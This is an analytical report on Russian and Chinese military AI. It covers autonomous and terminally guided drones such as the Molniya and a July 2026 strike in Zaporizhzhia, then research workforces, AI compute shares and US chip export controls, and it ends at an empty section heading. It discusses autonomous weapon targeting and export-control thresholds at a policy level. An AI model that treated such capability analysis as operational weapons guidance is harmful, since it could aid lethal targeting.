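# How Much Military AI Russia and China Can Sustain, and Why Estimates Are Often Too High

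## What does it mean to sustain a military AI capability?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in drone video, steering a weapon onto it or proposing a plan of attack. A 2018 US Defense Department strategy, quoted by the think tank NIPP (2026), defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". This definition covers both a chatbot that needs a data centre full of chips and a circuit board worth a few hundred dollars inside a plywood drone. A country that is weak in the first kind of AI can still be dangerous with the second.

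*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that Russia does not compete in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Russian developers adapt Western and Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Yet on 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone with no pilot killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators said that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and that, once it was close, its software picked the object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone struck a wall instead. *How Russia Developed the First Killer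 AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) attributes the contrast between Russia's weakness in frontier models and its use of such a drone to heavy investment in narrow military uses of machine learning.

One strike doesn't show how much Russia can do. A handful of good engineers can build a few such drones in a workshop, but launching them every week, with spare parts, trained crews and new software each time Ukraine changes its defences, requires factories, schools and money. *Sustained capability* is a military ability that a country can produce in quantity, staff, repair and keep updating while an opponent adapts to it. Many public claims about Russian and Chinese military AI are about abilities that fall well short of this.

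### What the software does, and who picks the target

Armed forces use AI for intelligence analysis, decision support and autonomy in weapons. In intelligence analysis, software sorts what sensors collect. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russian systems already use neural networks to recognise objects in video, radar returns and underwater sound as the data come in. A decision-support system also proposes targets or actions to a commander, who decides. Russian military writers want one that forecasts the pace of an advance and the likely losses, then lays out alternative plans. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) counts the American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta among existing decision-support systems. The boundary between analysis and decision support is loose, because a program that marks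 tanks on a screen for analysis starts to provide decision support once it ranks them and suggests which to hit first.

Autonomy in weapons gets most of the attention, and the terms used to describe it cause confusion. Most drones over Ukraine work by remote control, with a pilot watching the camera picture and steering over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. Radio links are vulnerable to electronic warfare, the jamming, deceiving or locating of an opponent's radio links, radar and satellite navigation. One answer to jamming is terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a human has already chosen. On the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, the operator marks a target on the video, and the software keeps following that shape even if the link fails. Bondar stresses that the software cannot identify the shape, so it cannot tell a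 tank from a lorry. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without a human choosing it.

The Pentagon draws nearly the same line in its Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered it to review in 2026. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by their technical sophistication. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out how broadly that phrase can be read. If a commander sends drones after a formation of tanks and the formation scatters, it is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks. A weapon's autonomy also depends on what it is permitted to do, as well as what it is built to do. The American firm Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission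 by itself, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

The Zaporizhzhia strike is a borderline case. A human chose the target if it was the gas station, but the software chose it if it was a propane tank. The investigators treat the strike as autonomous, which seems the better reading because no operator was in contact with the drone when it selected its target. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, described the weapon more modestly as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

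Claims of a "first" depend on the same definitions. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous drone, in February 2025. A Ukrainian developer has announced that AI-controlled drones killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 test, according to QOSHE's *Ukraine's Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026). Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and finds and attacks radar transmitters on its own, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition without modern AI.

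### Four stages: announced, demonstrated, used in combat, sustained

Any claim about a military AI system belongs at one of four stages.

| Stage | Evidence that a system has reached it | What often goes missing before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A strategy, a minister's speech, a tender, a mock-up at a trade fair | Working software, and a firm able to build it |
| Demonstrated | A trial or exercise in which observers know what the software did and what people did | An enemy who jams, hides and shoots back |
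| Used in combat | Wreckage, recovered code or independent accounts that point to a particular attack | Numbers, crews, repairs, a steady supply of parts |
| Sustained | Use over many months, routine training, new versions after the opponent has adapted | (A country can fall back from here if parts or people run out) |

The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt never got its swarm past the first stage. In 2021 it presented Grom, a large combat drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Two years later the company announced a partnership to develop swarm-control software, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own efforts had failed. In 2024 it showed only a revised airframe. Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm to CSIS that anyone had used such a swarm. This is some evidence that no one had, because Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat. By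 August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Another Russian project, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, got further before it failed. It was meant to give frontline units secure radios, computers and a shared live picture of the battlefield. Russian forces reportedly used it in the Kavkaz 2016 exercise, and production began by 2018. CSIS reports that in the field its data links were unreliable, units integrated it unevenly and it coped poorly with electronic warfare. A production order alone is therefore weak evidence of sustained capability. In August 2025 Russia's defence minister announced Svod, a new system for the same job, but CSIS could not establish whether its design was new or reworked from earlier projects.

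Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. The Russian military puts its AI for images and sound at levels 6 to 9, and its AI for text at 1 to 3. The range from 6 to 9 is very broad, since level 6 is a prototype that works in a realistic setting and level 9 is a system with a record of successful operation in combat. The scale also doesn't measure whether a system stays useful after the enemy has studied it.

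Russia's tests of self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia are evidence of the third stage but not the fourth. Ukraine says that the tests began in May 2026, and some of the drones failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news site's account of the investigation, reports that machine vision has so far been used at scale only after an operator has picked the target. The drones tested were Molniyas. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya carries basic AI for terminal guidance, but self-targeting on the same airframe is still experimental. The claim that Russia mass-produces AI drones is therefore true of terminal guidance, but nobody has shown that it is true of autonomous weapons.

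Glaz/Groza, a less glamorous program that links drone pilots to artillery, comes nearer to the fourth stage. Glaz turns drone footage into coordinates and Groza calculates the firing data, which cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Trial versions seem to have reached units in early 2024. By August 2025 drone crews and gun batteries used it routinely, and a military academy and at least one other drone school taught it. Later versions let units reserve radio frequencies because Russian crews kept jamming one another. Much of this is ordinary automation with digital maps and firing tables, so it is better evidence of Russia's ability to spread useful software than of its AI.

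Systems do not always pass through the stages in order. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garage workshops. Reports of its use at the front first appeared in May 2024, and the state then paid for larger production. Wreckage may be the first public sign that such a weapon exists.

### What an outsider can see

Strategies and speeches show what leaders want, and they are most informative where leaders admit a weakness, because they have little reason to invent one. Russia's national AI strategy, for example, names the United States and China as the leading powers and does not present Russia as a rival in frontier research. Budgets show how much a state is willing to commit, though published figures leave out secret programmes and money can be lost on projects like Grom.

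Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, published in 2023 and 2024. The tenders show specifically what Chinese officers wanted to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered anything that worked, whether units adopted it or how it performed. The collection contains no classified documents. Many of the tenders are for small sums, which suggests trial purchases.

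Research papers show which problems a country's scientists are working on, and sometimes how they rate their own side, but not whether their methods were ever used outside the laboratory. In early 2025 Russian military scholars wrote that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. Such an admission is more credible than a boast, although people who want funding also have reason to say their side is behind.

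Wreckage is the hardest evidence to fake in bulk. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had cameras and no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. Each of the two that reporters examined held a small Nvidia computer, which the company identified from photographs. Ukrainian officials say they could read the unencrypted contents, including code for the kinds of objects the drone would attack. The code is the most important of these findings, but the only source for it is one side in the war. The wreckage that reporters photographed also came from different drones than the one that killed the three civilians. Wreckage can also show that a claim was exaggerated. When Ukrainian specialists took apart Kronshtadt's Orion, which the company had advertised for its AI, they found many commercial American parts and no advanced onboard computing. A single wreck cannot show how many more drones are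 coming or how often they hit.

Video is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems, because a hit by a skilled pilot can look the same as a hit by software. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero credited its Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that flies over an area until a target is found and then destroys itself in the attack), with striking a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian technical specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path fitted a human pilot better than autonomous guidance in the final approach. Parades and staged displays are even weaker evidence. Desmarais, in *'AI is the key to global power status'*, quotes Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University on Chinese films of robot dogs: "We don't know if the robot … is being controlled by people off-screen."

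Leaks and unguarded remarks can reveal what official statements leave out. A Lancet operator mentioned in an interview an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA Aero sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. She also followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed to the public. Such material is detailed and appears quickly, but the people who post it choose what to share, and outsiders can seldom check it without a second source. Bondar checked it against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

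### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence agencies write for governments that must decide what to buy and whom to deter, and they keep most of their work secret. Defence ministries publish some assessments, which also help them explain their budgets to parliaments. Ukraine's military intelligence service lists the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons on a public site called War Sanctions, which, as its name suggests, is meant to support sanctions. Think tanks usually write to change policy. Probasco and colleagues, for example, end with advice on export controls and Pentagon purchasing. Companies want sales, and according to Just Security, contractors will describe a weapon's autonomy in whatever terms win the contract. Each of these motives can bias an estimate, though none makes it wrong by itself.

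### Overstated or underrated

Those who think the danger is overstated use the term threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, a 2022 paper from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that many American assessments rely on poor or distorted evidence and worst-case language, until "China becomes 10 feet tall". It argues that this exaggeration diverts money from other needs, weakens moderates in Beijing and makes an unwanted war more likely. The paper covers China's forces in general and has little direct bearing on AI, so it gives reason to distrust rhetoric but does not measure any system's capability. Bresnick and Frank O'Donnell of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network told Desmarais that China's AI weapons have not been tested in a real conflict. O'Donnell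 added that China is short of the chips and computer systems needed to build them.

The opposing camp thinks Western confidence rests on the wrong measure. Probasco and colleagues accept that American companies lead in frontier models but deny that this means the American military will use AI better than the PLA. Their CSET article for *Foreign Affairs*, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), argues, according to The Decoder's summary, that slow procurement and quarrels with AI companies are eroding American advantages in computing power and operational experience. An expert in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are "good enough", a three-month lead matters less than speed of deployment and access to operational data. Roggeveen writes in *China's Military Is Now Leading* (2026) that China has gone from imitating Western technology to leading in military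 innovation. Bondar writes that early accounts of the Russian army as rigid and technically backward no longer fit what happens at the front.

Bresnick's views support both sides of the debate, but they are consistent. He gives no weight to robot videos, which belong to the first two stages, but he worries about how fast the PLA could move from a tender to a working system. The two sides mainly disagree about that speed, which is much easier to check for Russia than for China because Ukraine recovers Russian systems every week. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so there is almost no evidence about China at the third stage, and both sides rely on tenders, exercises and parades.

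## How large and how strong are the AI research workforces?

China's military AI has almost no combat record, so outsiders rely on what they can count in peacetime. Researchers are among the easiest to count because they publish papers, file patents and name their employers. They also matter for sustaining capability, since someone has to retrain a drone's recognition software each time the enemy changes its camouflage. By most counts China now has the largest AI research workforce, while the United States still does better on the most selective measures. The EU trails both on those measures, and Russia is very small on all of them. The evidence on how much of this carries over to the armed forces is much poorer.

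### Papers, patents and headcounts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, attributes 17.8 percent of the roughly 258,000 AI papers published in 2024 to China, 11.1 percent to Europe and 7.3 percent to the United States. These shares are low because 39 percent of the papers have no usable record of the authors' country. If those papers come from the same countries in the same proportions as the rest, the shares are about 29 percent for China, 18 percent for Europe and 12 percent for the United States. The survey covers only papers in English, which probably understates China's output.

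Other databases give different numbers. HSE University's *Публикационная активность в области ИИ* (2024), a Russian-language study of AI publishing that uses the commercial database Scopus, gives China 35.0 percent of AI papers for 2021–23, the United States 13.8 percent, and Russia, in 25th place, 0.9 percent. Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) reports, from a third database run by the company Digital Science, that in 2024 China published as many AI papers as the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. That database holds only about 60,000 AI papers for the year, less than a quarter of Stanford's number, so the counts clearly use different definitions of an AI paper. China comes first in all three. India comes second in the HSE figures, well ahead of the United States, which is a good reason not to judge research strength by the number of papers.

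The United States does better on more selective measures. At ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, only about 4 percent of papers earn a talk, and most appear as posters. According to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions had about 40 percent of the author affiliations on posters in April 2026 and American institutions about 30 percent. For talks it was the other way round. American institutions also contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and Chinese institutions to 41, a much narrower gap than in 2021, when the counts were 64 and 33.

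Even these figures may somewhat overstate China's strength. The Economist, which analysed the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, pointed out that Chinese academics often need top conference papers to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive company laboratories. Paper counts therefore miss a growing share of the strongest American research. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only 6 of those of 2024, although they built more than 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2025.

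The gap between countries is widest in patents. China received 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, against 12 percent for the United States and 3 percent for Europe. But 52 percent of later patents' citations to AI patents go to American ones, and 30 percent go to Chinese ones. About 44 percent of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19 percent of American ones. Patent counts and citations are both imperfect measures, since patent law differs between countries and inventors everywhere prefer to cite patents from their own country.

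Headcounts are the least comparable figures. Digital Science counts 30,000 active AI researchers in China, which The Economist reports is more than in America, Britain and Europe combined. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Zeki, counts 220,520 AI "authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, and about 120,000 in the eight EU countries it lists. Zeki's data leave out China. Because Digital Science and Zeki count different kinds of people, the sevenfold gap between their figures doesn't show that America has seven times as many AI researchers as China.

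The table collects the main figures. "Europe" marks a region wider than the EU, and "n/a" means that the source gives no figure.

| Measure | Year | Russia | China | United States | EU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers in English, 39% of them with no known country | 2024 | n/a | 17.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% (Europe) | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI papers in Scopus | 2021–23 | 0.9% | 35.0% | 13.8% | n/a | HSE University |
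| Share of all citations to AI papers | 2024 | n/a | 20.6% | 12.6% | 19.5% (Europe) | Stanford HAI |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, joint papers counting for each country | 2024 | n/a | 41 | 46 | n/a | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI patents granted worldwide | 2024 | n/a | 74.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% (Europe) | Stanford HAI |
| Share of citations that AI patents receive from later patents | 2010–24 | n/a | 29.8% | 51.9% | 4.2% (Europe) | Stanford HAI |
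| NeurIPS papers, by where the lead author works | 2025 | 10 | 2,152 | 1,810 | about 550 | The Economist |
| NeurIPS authors, by country of first degree | 2025 | n/a | about 50% | 12% | n/a | The Economist |
| New AI graduates a year, official count | 2022 | 3,048 | n/a | n/a | n/a | Bondar |

The EU's standing varies widely by measure. European papers attract almost as many citations as Chinese ones, yet the EU has under a tenth of the lead authors at NeurIPS, and well over half of those work in Germany and France. AI World found that Singapore and South Korea were each competitive with the whole EU among the 100 institutions that contributed most to ICLR 2026. Ellis also reports that the EU struggles to turn its research into patents and other applied results.

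### Where leading researchers train and where they work

To see where top researchers come from, The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 people who wrote a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025. About four times as many took their first degree in China as in the United States, but 37 percent now work in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones. The gap is smaller by workplace largely because many graduates of Chinese universities work in America. Among authors at American institutions, about 35 percent took their first degree in China, and the same share took it in the United States.

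The American share has fallen quickly. In the 2019 version of the same exercise, 59 percent of authors worked in the United States and 11 percent in China. In 2022 the figures were 42 and 28 percent. The Economist calculates that China could have twice as many top researchers as America by 2028 if the trend continues. This projection is a linear extrapolation from one conference, at which Chinese academics have special reasons to appear, so it is more reliable about the direction of the trend than about the date.

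The numbers could be changing because Chinese researchers are leaving America or because fewer are going there in the first place. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tested the first explanation in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* They traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who arrived after 2019, but the result is hard to reconcile with claims of a mass return.

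The ten who went back are important despite their small number. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Two of the ten took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

The larger change is that younger people increasingly stay in China. About a third of the NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were working in China in 2019, rising to 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. More are also returning. Among the Chinese authors who had earned graduate degrees abroad, 28 percent were back in China by 2025, compared with 12 percent in 2019. These return rates are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because they include people who went home straight after their studies and people who had studied outside America.

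The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American competitors in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it built with a mostly home-trained team. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* traces the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers. Over half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of those had returned to China.

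Better jobs and universities in China explain part of this, as do recruitment schemes such as the Qiming Plan, which offers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year plus research grants and help with housing. American policy has also contributed through visa delays and suspicion of Chinese scientists. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links with China. Stanford HAI finds that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the latest year alone, though slightly more people still arrive than leave.

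Chinese and American researchers still collaborate, though less than before. The share of papers they write together has been falling, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). But China was the most frequent partner of American, British and EU researchers in 2024, according to Digital Science data.

### Russia's losses and its targets

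Russia already had few AI researchers when many of its technical workers left. The lowest estimates of the loss come from the government. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said at the end of 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone, a tenth of the total. He also said that 80 percent of them still worked for the Russian market from abroad (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Code running out*, 2023). The ministry later said that 66,000 had come back in 2023. If the figures for departures and returns are both right, the lasting loss is about 3 percent of IT specialists.

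Independent estimates are higher. Johannes Wachs of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna estimated how many developers had left Russia using GitHub, the website where programmers share code and often list their country. By the end of June 2022, 8.6 percent of Russian developers had changed their listed country and another 11.3 percent had deleted it, Novaya Gazeta Europe reports. Elsewhere in Eastern Europe, the figures were 2.4 and 1.9 percent. Subtracting these as normal turnover leaves 6 percent who had probably moved and up to 9 percent more who may have. The mobilisation of September 2022 then set off a second wave, and the newspaper's headline put the total at perhaps one developer in four.

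The highest estimate of departures, in RCDA's *The Great IT Escape*, comes from an émigré group that traced 271 people who had taken part in a Russian programming conference and lived in Russia in 2019. It found that 95 of them, or 35 percent, had left, and concluded that the whole industry had lost about a third of its staff. Conference speakers are more skilled and more mobile than the average programmer, so their departure rate can't be applied to the whole industry.

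The number of people who returned is just as disputed. The Moscow Times (2024) reported an estimate that more than half of the IT specialists who had left were still abroad, which conflicts with the ministry's figure that two-thirds had returned. For emigrants of all professions, bne IntelliNews' *Russia's war-driven brain drain reverses* gives a return rate of up to 45 percent. Mironenko's *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?* cites OutRush research that found no more than 8 percent had returned since summer 2023. The periods differ, which explains some of the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that some of the most dramatic numbers have no transparent method behind them, and that people who return often plan to try emigrating again. In an earlier OutRush survey, 16 percent of emigrants had gone back to Russia between March and September 2022, and around four-fifths of those had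 then left again.

A lasting loss of 5 to 10 percent of Russia's IT staff fits most of this evidence, though nobody has measured it directly and AI researchers are a small part of the group. *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* (Балабанова and Лазенкова, 2026), a Russian-language study of IT emigration, found that highly qualified specialists were the most likely to leave. It also cites the ministry's 2023 estimate that Russia was short of 500,000 to 700,000 IT specialists. That is at least five times the official number of emigrants, so emigration worsened an existing shortage.

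The exodus's effect on military work is hard to isolate. The U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) lists it among the reasons Russia has fallen short of its aims for military AI, but gives no staff numbers. Russia began mass-producing the Molniya with terminal guidance after the exodus. Object recognition in video is a mature field with many published methods that a fairly small team can adapt. Losing senior people probably hurts Russia more in areas with fewer published methods to copy.

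Russia also produces a small share of the world's AI papers. Russian authors wrote 854 in 2023, up from 673 the year before, but their share of the world total fell from 0.89 to 0.82 percent. The number of Russian papers among the most-cited 1 percent fell from 13 to 7, although a one-year change in such small numbers means little.

Russia's national AI strategy calls for 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, which requires average growth of more than 22 percent a year. It also calls for 450 papers a year at top conferences and another 450 in leading journals by then.

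The conference target is ambitious but plausible. Skoltech (2026), a technical university in Moscow, says it produced around 20 percent of Russia's papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and more than 300 such papers between 2020 and 2026. The periods don't quite match, but this suggests a national total of very roughly 250 papers a year. Yandex Research, the laboratory of Russia's largest internet company, reported 15 papers for 2025. Even 450 papers would be less than a tenth of the number NeurIPS alone accepted in 2025. Graduate numbers are a better guide than paper counts to whether Russia has the workforce it needs, because its strategy is to adapt foreign models, which requires competent engineers more than original researchers.

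### Why the totals say little about military staff

None of the surveys above separates military researchers from civilian ones, and no comparable public headcount of defence AI researchers exists for Russia, China, the United States and the EU. Secrecy is the obvious reason. Scientists who move to classified work may stop publishing, so the data can miss the researchers most relevant to a military count.

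The share of AI papers from government institutions is the nearest available proxy for the size of China's military AI research workforce, but it is a weak one. In 2024 that share was 25 percent, about twice the share in the United States. The category includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which does a great deal of civilian research, and leaves out most of the universities tied to the defence industry. Seven of these universities, known in China as the Seven Sons of National Defence, report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They include Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, and they train engineers for state arms makers while also doing ordinary teaching and research. A paper from one of them on spotting small objects in aerial photographs could be useful for drones or crop surveys, and the listed affiliation doesn't show which use was intended.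 The United States also mixes academic and military research, for example at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In China, this mixing means the military research workforce could be much larger than government papers suggest.

Security clearance rules reduce the number of researchers available for classified work in the United States. Clearance normally requires US citizenship, and only about a third of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in the United States. That share is only a rough guide to citizenship, because many of the others have since become citizens. Even so, a large part of the talent that puts America near the top of the table cannot readily move to classified projects. In the EU, each member state clears its own people, which makes it harder to pool researchers across borders.

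Civilian employers also compete for the same people. Of the 87 Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in America, 41 work for companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms. The Pentagon mostly reaches such people through contracts with their employers, so it depends on whether those companies want the work. The Chinese returnees whose jobs Sheehan and Zhuang describe went to start-ups, technology companies and universities. The PLA has complained about a shortage of technical staff, despite the size of the national workforce.

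A count of staff at Russian defence institutes would miss some of the most useful people. Bondar found that AI reaches the battlefield most successfully through firms that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more data and can test their software in daily use. The count would also miss the volunteers who designed the first Molniya drones. The state has some hold over civilian programmers too, since tech workers can get an exemption from military service. The Moscow Times lists that exemption among the reasons emigrants came home.

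## How much computing power and which AI models can each country use?

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, or compute. China has 10 to 15 percent, and the EU has under 5 percent. None of the main estimates lists Russia separately. These gaps matter much more for frontier models than for the software on a drone.

### Where the chips are

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

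*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the best recent split by country. It uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures electricity instead of calculations, which puts the share at about 11 percent. This figure is probably higher because the chips China can get do less work per watt.

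The figure for the EU is less well supported because it comes from a bank's slide, MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which cites Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. But it fits Epoch's finding that Germany and France play only a marginal role, and Europe 2031's forecast of about 5 percent for Europe in 2031.

| What is counted | United States | China | EU | Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
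| AI compute added since 2022, by country | 72% | about 10% | n/a | n/a | Epoch AI |
| Large clusters of AI chips, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | marginal (Germany, France) | n/a | Epoch AI |
| Frontier AI compute, 2025–26 | 75% | 15% | under 5% | n/a | MUFG |
| Compute owned by companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | n/a | just over 5% | n/a | n/a | Epoch AI |

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty for China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12 percent of Stanford HAI's world figure, which is close to the customs-based estimate. But Epoch AI counts only chips that entered China, and Chinese companies can use more computing power than those chips provide because they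 also rent it abroad.

Companies own most of this compute, and the figures do not separate out military use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Pentagon therefore gets access to most of it through contracts, as it does with AI researchers.

### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026 it relaxed the rules for one class of chip and tightened them for computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

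In January, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) relaxed the American rules on selling China chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The bureau, which runs export controls, had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for any such sale. It now judges each application separately. The exporter must certify that the sale does not breach the rules on military users and uses, and that shipments of the product to China will stay below half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

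Few H200s have reached China so far. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, but China also requires import licences. The first limited deliveries under those licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The American licences seem to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those must stay outside mainland China.

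These numbers are much smaller than the sales that critics of the January rule feared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The tighter rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s,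 whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion from these countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to judge the effect.

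These controls now apply mainly to chips. The November rule also formally scrapped most of an unenforced January 2025 regulation, including its export controls on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's new chips are far more powerful. Huawei's expected output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch's range.

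Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But if the newest Ascend sells for about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as the B300. Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed when a trained model is generating answers.

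Two bottlenecks limit Huawei's production of AI chips. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, so SMIC fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. About a third of the chips Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026 need foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch projects that the stockpile will run out this year, so some of China's current output is not sustained capability. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

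Nvidia's lead depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war over Taiwan would cut American supply too. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

A share of under 4 percent is still a large amount of computing power, because Nvidia supplies most of the world. Huawei's 2026 output could fill ten data centres the size of the largest one Epoch has documented for the company. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already train very large models, though perhaps slowly and at higher cost.

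### Russia's one exaflop

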